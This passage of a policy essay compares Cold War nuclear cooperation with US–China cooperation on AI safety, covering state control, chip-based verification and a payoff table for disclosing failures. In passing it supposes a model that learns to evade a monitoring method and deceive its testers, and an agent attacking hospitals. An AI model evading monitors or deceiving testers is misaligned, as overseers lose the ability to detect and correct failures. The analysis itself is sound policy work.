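Agnew came back from Lop Nur with a request from his hosts for help with permissive action links, electronic locks that keep a nuclear weapon from detonating until someone enters a code. The Department of Energy refused, citing the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Agnew thought this very shortsighted. The legal reason also looks doubtful, since the treaty forbids helping countries without nuclear weapons to get them, and China had tested its first bomb in 1964.

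The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Keep your enemies safer* (2024) that how easily rivals can share a safety technology depends partly on its complexity. One government can describe a simple safety device to another in a document. Sharing a complex device requires tacit knowledge, so specialists have to work together for some time and may reveal things about the weapons they are trying to make safe.

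The basic idea of a code lock can be explained in one sentence, and a rival's engineers could try to build their own version from it. One-point safety is much harder to explain without risk. It means that if a warhead's explosive goes off by accident at any single point, there will be no significant nuclear yield. This depends on the warhead's design, so an American who taught a Chinese colleague how to achieve it would have to discuss how warheads work. Hecker and his colleagues suspected in 1994 that Chinese warheads lacked one-point safety, so the help China seemed to need most was also the most dangerous to give.

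The laboratories could help protect nuclear material at Russian weapons sites without exchanging warhead designs. Portal monitors work the same way whatever the warhead looks like, which helps explain why the laboratories could install them there. Staff still had to visit the sites.

Close contact also teaches people how an institution works. Hecker argues that Chinese scientists cared less about American secrets than about how the Americans built and ran their laboratories, because working methods stay useful after secrets go out of date. He uses this to rebut the claim that China's program rests on theft. A skeptic could reply that if the academy later rebuilt itself on the American model, as Hecker believes, legal visits may have strengthened a rival more than a stolen drawing would have. Hecker answers that China was determined to build a first-class program anyway, which is plausible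 but impossible to test.

RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) suggests that avoiding technical matters may be safer when engaging on AI, and recommends subjects such as risk management protocols and incident reporting. But it also finds from the history of the locks that earlier contact between experts can be critical to later cooperation. These points are in some tension, because officials who exchange only forms and protocols will avoid leaks, but their specialists may not know one another when a harder problem arises.

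### Where the comparison with AI fails

By the 1990s, governments had spent decades deciding which facts about nuclear weapons were secret, so the laboratories could show visitors a fence or a seal with a fairly clear idea of what they were revealing. AI developers have not settled what is safe to share. A training method that makes a model more obedient may also make it more useful, and developers may not discover this until after they have shared it. AI safety staff would therefore find it harder to follow a rule like the one at Los Alamos, where visitors toured the open research areas and stayed out of the classified ones.

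The weapons laboratories also did not compete for customers, so better security at Arzamas-16 did not hurt Los Alamos commercially. OpenAI and DeepSeek sell similar products, and each could gain from the other's methods. Military rivalry can be worse than commercial rivalry, but the United States and Russia were not racing to develop a new weapon in 1994, while American and Chinese AI developers are now trying to overtake one another.

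Russia's nuclear complex was also under enormous financial stress, and the laboratory program paid Russian institutes for their work and bought Russian equipment. This gave people who might have distrusted the Americans a reason to let them in. China's weapons laboratories had no comparable crisis in the 1990s, and cooperation with them stayed slower and narrower. Leading Chinese AI companies don't depend on American grants either, so on this point the Chinese exchanges are the better guide to AI cooperation.

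Nuclear security work is also unusually easy to inspect. An auditor can check whether a monitor is installed at the gate and count the disks in a store. If American engineers helped a Chinese developer build a better sandbox for its agents, neither side could be sure that the sandbox would contain the next model. The 1990s programs could pay a laboratory when it delivered a working product, but in an AI safety program the two sides would first have to agree on how to tell whether the product worked.

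## The case for cooperation run by states

A company can decline to join a safety exchange, and one that joins can withhold its worst results. A government could forbid both. Some researchers have therefore proposed giving states much more control over AI safety, with companies answering to governments. Their proposals go well beyond today's institutes and summits, so the limited record of official AI talks isn't a fair test of what they propose.

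### Rules for every developer

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) starts with national law. A government would require companies to notify it before a frontier training run (the long computation that produces a new model), report their security measures and large data centers, and share their safety test results. Later, it could require companies to get approval before training or releasing a risky model. These rules would also bind companies that never joined the Frontier Model Forum, such as xAI.

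Belfield would enforce the rules by controlling access to chips. A company that refused to comply could not get enough advanced chips to train a frontier model. An international agency would check each country's regulation, and countries without a certified system could not import the chips. He thinks this is practical because regulators could focus on five to ten companies and many steps in the chip supply chain have only one to three suppliers. He concedes that the plan would be much less attractive if developers learned to build frontier models with far less computing power, or with chips spread over many sites. The threat to withhold chips also weakens as China gets better at making its own.

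A duty to disclose is of little use if officials can't understand what they receive. CAISSI, with its small budget, would struggle to assess every American training run. Belfield proposes that outside auditors and government institutes do much of the work. Governments could also borrow engineers from the developers. Britain and the United States did something similar during the Second World War, when British scientists joined the American atomic bomb project. Arneson's State Department memorandum, *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, quotes the 1943 Quebec Agreement, which promised "full and effective interchange" between researchers working on the same part of the project. Borrowed staff bring tacit knowledge that a report would leave out, but an engineer who expects to return to OpenAI may hesitate to criticize the company.

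Another answer is a technical agency with its own legal authority, whose staff can order a test or send a warning without asking a minister. Under the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, the new US Atomic Energy Commission could demand reports on uranium and had to recall nuclear material from users who ignored its safety standards. But the Commission also made atomic bombs, so it set safety standards for a technology it produced. An AI agency would be more credible if it neither owned a developer nor promoted its country's AI industry. CAISI does not meet this condition, since it also works for American dominance of technical standards.

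### Inspectors and intelligence agencies

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would stop AI from advancing far beyond human ability until developers can do this safely. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that considers such AI likely to be catastrophic. They argue that only states can organize a halt, because anyone who stops alone will be overtaken. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused without enforcing the halt elsewhere, another country would probably catch up within a couple of years. Governments that impose the same delay on everyone also avoid the antitrust problem that companies face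 when they agree to a delay themselves.

The proposed agreement limits the number of calculations, or floating-point operations, used to train a model. It bans training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations and requires approval and monitoring for those between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>. These limits apply only to new training, so people could keep using existing models. But no developer could train another model on the scale of China's DeepSeek-R1, which took about four times the upper limit.

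Intelligence agencies would find the chips by combining supply records, electricity use, whistleblower reports and surprise inspections. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which cost about $500,000 in total in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. Belfield describes a less intrusive check in which an auditor sends mathematical challenges to randomly selected chips. The auditor learns nothing about what a chip is calculating, but one that fails to answer in time may be busy with an unreported training run.

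These checks are much better at measuring computing power than at revealing safety failures. An inspector could confirm that a data center trained a large model without learning that the model had deceived its testers. Scher and colleagues would also use interviews and whistleblowers to enforce limits on research, which might reveal such a failure. They admit that verification could leak sensitive information and that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist. They also acknowledge that regulators don't know how to align advanced AI any better than anyone else does. This is a problem for any plan to make officials responsible for safety research, but less so for a halt, because inspectors can count chips without knowing how to align a model.

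### Bargains that companies can't make

Governments can offer concessions on one subject to get cooperation on another. Belfield proposes offering chips in return for regulation. Scher and colleagues propose offering security and access to AI infrastructure, with sanctions for countries that refuse.

Britain and the United States made a bargain of this kind in January 1948. Britain had accumulated more uranium than it needed, while the American program was running short. The United States obtained most of the later supply, and the two countries and Canada agreed to exchange information in nine areas. They made the arrangement informal, and officials believed it would not need Senate approval, according to a briefing text in U.S. State Department files. Arneson reports that the United States consistently got most of the ore but shared less information than the British wanted. It is harder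 to check whether a partner has been frank than to measure how much ore has been delivered. China would face the same difficulty if it traded a tariff cut for American safety data.

Governments also represent their industries' interests in negotiations. In the Quebec Agreement, Britain gave up any claim to postwar commercial benefits beyond what the American president considered fair. If wartime allies were already bargaining over future profits, American and Chinese officials will probably protect their developers' secrets too. Leaving safety talks to technical agencies could reduce this pressure, but those agencies could not offer concessions on tariffs or computer chips. Negotiators therefore have to choose between keeping safety talks separate from other disputes and using other issues to strengthen the talks.

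Military AI is the clearest case for official cooperation, because no company can promise how an army will use its weapons. Melanie Sisson, for example, proposes that both presidents should quickly learn of an incident in nuclear command systems, which would require a channel run by the two governments. The governments may still refuse to report accidents involving military AI, just as they left nuclear weapons off the list of facilities covered by the 1986 convention on nuclear accidents.

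### When it pays to reveal a failure

Whether a government would be more candid than a company depends on what each stands to lose. In a simple model, a party reveals a failure if:

**Expected loss avoided > lost advantage + blame**

A party that warns others of a failure avoids a loss equal to the further harm the warning would prevent, weighted by how much the party cares about that harm, plus the penalty it could expect if someone else exposed the failure.

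Suppose a developer's new model has learned to evade a monitoring method that other developers also use. Without a warning, there is a 20 percent chance of another accident causing 100 units of harm, so the expected harm is 20 units. A warning would prevent it. The numbers are invented for illustration.

| Illustrative units | Private firm | Regulator | State that owns its developer |
|---|---|---|---|
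| Expected harm that it counts | 30% of 20 = 6 | 80% of 20 = 16 | 60% of 20 = 12 |
| Chance of exposure × penalty | 20% × 10 = 2 | 20% × 10 = 2 | 10% × 20 = 2 |
| **Expected loss avoided** | **8** | **18** | **14** |
| Lost advantage | 5 | 2 | 15 |
| Blame | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| **Cost of disclosure** | **9** | **6** | **21** |
| Decision | Stay silent | Disclose | Stay silent |

The firm counts only the harm that would drive away customers or lead to lawsuits. The regulator cares more about the public and has no product to protect. The state owner also cares about the public, but it fears showing a military rival what its model can do. It is also less likely to be exposed because it controls the staff and the records.

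The firm narrowly prefers to conceal the failure. If a law doubled the penalty for concealment to 20, disclosing would avoid an expected loss of 10, and the firm would disclose. This supports the argument for compulsion. But the regulator also depends on such a law, because it can't pass on a failure that the firm has hidden from it.

Doubling the state owner's penalty would raise the loss it could expect to avoid by disclosing to only 16, well below the 21 it would lose. Even if it counted all the harm, including harm abroad, the loss avoided would be 22, just enough for it to disclose. Its decision depends mostly on how much advantage it would lose, and it would disclose if this fell below 8. A short warning naming the affected systems might meet that condition, but a full technical report probably would not. Other governments could also change the result by detecting failures themselves,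 but the chance of exposure would have to rise above 45 percent.

The regulator's candor depends on which losses it counts. If the president ordered it to count the state owner's lost advantage of 15 instead of its own 2, its total loss from being candid would rise to 19, and it would stay silent. Under these assumptions, whether the decision-maker is independent of strategic policy matters more than whether it is public or private.

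A British accident partly fits the model. On October 10, 1957, a fire broke out at Windscale, in northwest England, in a reactor that made plutonium for the military. The fire burned for 16 hours and released radioactive particles. Prime Minister Harold Macmillan, who was then trying to restore nuclear cooperation with the United States, told Parliament that he wanted to give "the fullest possible information" but published only a "less technical version" of the inquiry's report (Hansard, 1957).

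The full findings of the British inquiry into the nuclear accident came out thirty years later. An official of Britain's Atomic Energy Authority, quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *British Nuclear Accident Cover-up Stirs Controversy*, said that the guidance had been "primarily concerned" with how Americans would react to full disclosure. The government therefore withheld the findings from the British public because it feared losing an advantage. But it did give information from the inquiry to an American atomic energy team, so a government may tell an ally about a failure that it hides from its own citizens. The model treats disclosure as a single choice, which is too simple.

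The case also shows the limits of relying on a technical agency. The Authority ran Windscale, and Macmillan ordered the rewrite after members of the Authority expressed concern about the findings.

### What the 1946 Act did to Britain

The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* is a useful precedent for a state taking control of a powerful technology. It transferred the bomb program, along with the government's production plants, nuclear material and technical information, from the US Army to the civilian Atomic Energy Commission. It also created a category of "restricted data," which covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing the material for them, or using that material to generate power, unless the Commission decided that publication would do no harm.

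The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 barred exchanging information with other countries about industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed. The death penalty, which accounts of the law often mention, applied only to people who intended to injure the United States, and only if the jury recommended it. Someone who shared restricted data with reason to believe that it would give a foreign country an advantage faced up to ten years in prison. That was probably enough to stop an American engineer from discussing a reactor problem with a former British colleague.

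The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 was only one cause of the wartime nuclear partnership's end. In November 1945, the leaders of the United States, Britain and Canada had signed a memorandum calling for "full and effective cooperation." But talks on carrying it out broke down the following April, four months before the Act became law. Truman later said he had meant only basic science, not help with building plants. According to Brown's *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation*, Roosevelt had also promised Churchill in 1944 that they would collaborate fully after the war, without telling anyone in his government. Senator Brien McMahon, the Act's sponsor, later told Churchill that there would have been no such law if Congress had seen the wartime agreement. A secret promise between leaders could not protect the exchange between scientists once new people took charge.

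Soviet espionage made Congress more cautious. News of a spy ring in Canada broke while Congress was debating the bill, and the section called "Dissemination of Information" became "Control of Information." In 1950, Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the British program, confessed to giving the Soviet Union bomb secrets he had learned at Los Alamos. By then the United States had its uranium, and his confession ended the little remaining prospect of a joint program.

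Britain secretly launched its own bomb program in January 1947 and built the Windscale reactors for it (Hampshire, 2022, *The story of the Windscale Piles*). Decades later, a manager of the building that had caught fire told Bellona, an environmental group, that there had probably been basic misunderstandings of the technology, which the British might have avoided if they had known more about American practice. This is one person's opinion, and the exact cause of the fire remains uncertain, but secrecy between allies could have made an accident more likely.

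He blamed the 1946 Act for making such an exchange impossible, which was no longer quite true by 1957. *Public Law 235* (U.S. Congress, 1951) had allowed the Commission to share some data on reactors, though never on weapon design. The commissioners first had to agree unanimously, and the president had to approve in writing after written advice from the National Security Council. Congress's atomic energy committee then had to be given thirty days' notice while Congress was in session. A procedure like this might suit a long-term research agreement, but it would be far too slow for warning another country about an AI agent attacking its hospitals.

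### How cooperation returned in 1958

The two air forces had begun planning together in 1956 when the Suez crisis interrupted the talks. Britain and France had tried to seize the Suez Canal from Egypt without American support. In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, which made Americans fear that they were falling behind. Britain successfully tested a hydrogen bomb the next month. The test gave Britain more to offer the United States, which had more reason to want a partner after Sputnik.

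Personal contact helped too. Macmillan knew President Eisenhower from the war and wrote to him proposing that the two countries pool their efforts. Lewis Strauss, who headed the American commission, had long been less willing than Eisenhower to share information. He became more willing partly because of his working relationship with Edwin Plowden, the head of Britain's Atomic Energy Authority. Strauss's earlier resistance shows that giving a technical agency more authority won't necessarily make it more open.

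Eisenhower signed changes to the law on July 2, 1958, and the American and British governments signed the Mutual Defence Agreement the next day. At a meeting in late August, the Americans disclosed details of nine weapon designs and the British of seven. Each side had solved problems that the other still faced, and one British scientist estimated that his country had gained two years of knowledge. The agreement has survived many changes of government, and in 2024 the two countries extended it indefinitely.

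This agreement is excellent evidence that states can cooperate deeply on highly secret technology for a long time. AI developers have disclosed no comparable exchanges. However, the agreement's purpose was to strengthen each country's nuclear forces, so it is much weaker evidence that governments would share as much for safety.

The new channel also took almost twelve years after the 1946 Act to open, and it was narrow. The amended law let the United States share weapons data only with countries that had already made substantial progress of their own, and only Britain qualified. Britain had to develop dangerous weapons separately before it could learn from its ally, and it could not legitimately pass on American information without permission. The U.S. Code's *Policy of Commission* (2018) still bars the exchange of restricted data with other nations except where the law authorizes it. An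 AI channel on these terms might help Britain but would exclude most countries that American AI agents could harm.

The British government told Parliament little about this. Three months before the agreement, a member asked Foreign Secretary Selwyn Lloyd what the government had done to urge repeal of the 1946 Act. Lloyd replied that repeal was "a domestic matter" for Washington and that lobbying for it would be inappropriate, according to Hansard (1958).

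### If the state ran an AI developer

A government that took control of a frontier developer could learn of its failures directly by reading its agents' records, without a reporting law, an invitation or an outside auditor. OpenAI told Australia about the Medicare breach 29 days after recording it internally. A government in charge of the company could have ordered it to send the warning the same day. A government that controlled several developers could also make each of them fix the same fault, without persuading rivals to share information about it.

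If states ran cooperation, however, companies would need permission for independent contacts such as OpenAI's exchange of evidence with Hugging Face. METR's right to publish its findings from inside Anthropic without approval would be hard to reconcile with official secrecy, and the whistleblowers Scher and colleagues partly rely on would risk prosecution.

How much contact between researchers survived would depend on secrecy law. In *Security Classification of Information*, Quist describes the atomic energy acts of 1946 and 1954 as the only American statutes, as of his writing, to establish a program restricting the spread of information. A government that owned a developer could classify its work under ordinary secrecy rules, but it would probably need a new law to impose atomic-style secrecy on universities and private companies. Without one, their researchers could keep talking to foreign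 colleagues about their own models even after the state's laboratory stopped doing so.

Congress could limit the damage by giving safety staff standing permission to warn any victim of an attack, describe the flaw that the agent used, and compare stolen credentials. Officials would still review disclosures about training methods and unreleased capabilities. The director of China's nuclear weapons academy had a similar freedom to approve scientific exchanges in the 1990s. But his government could withdraw that freedom at any time, just as a state could withdraw any permission it gave an AI laboratory.
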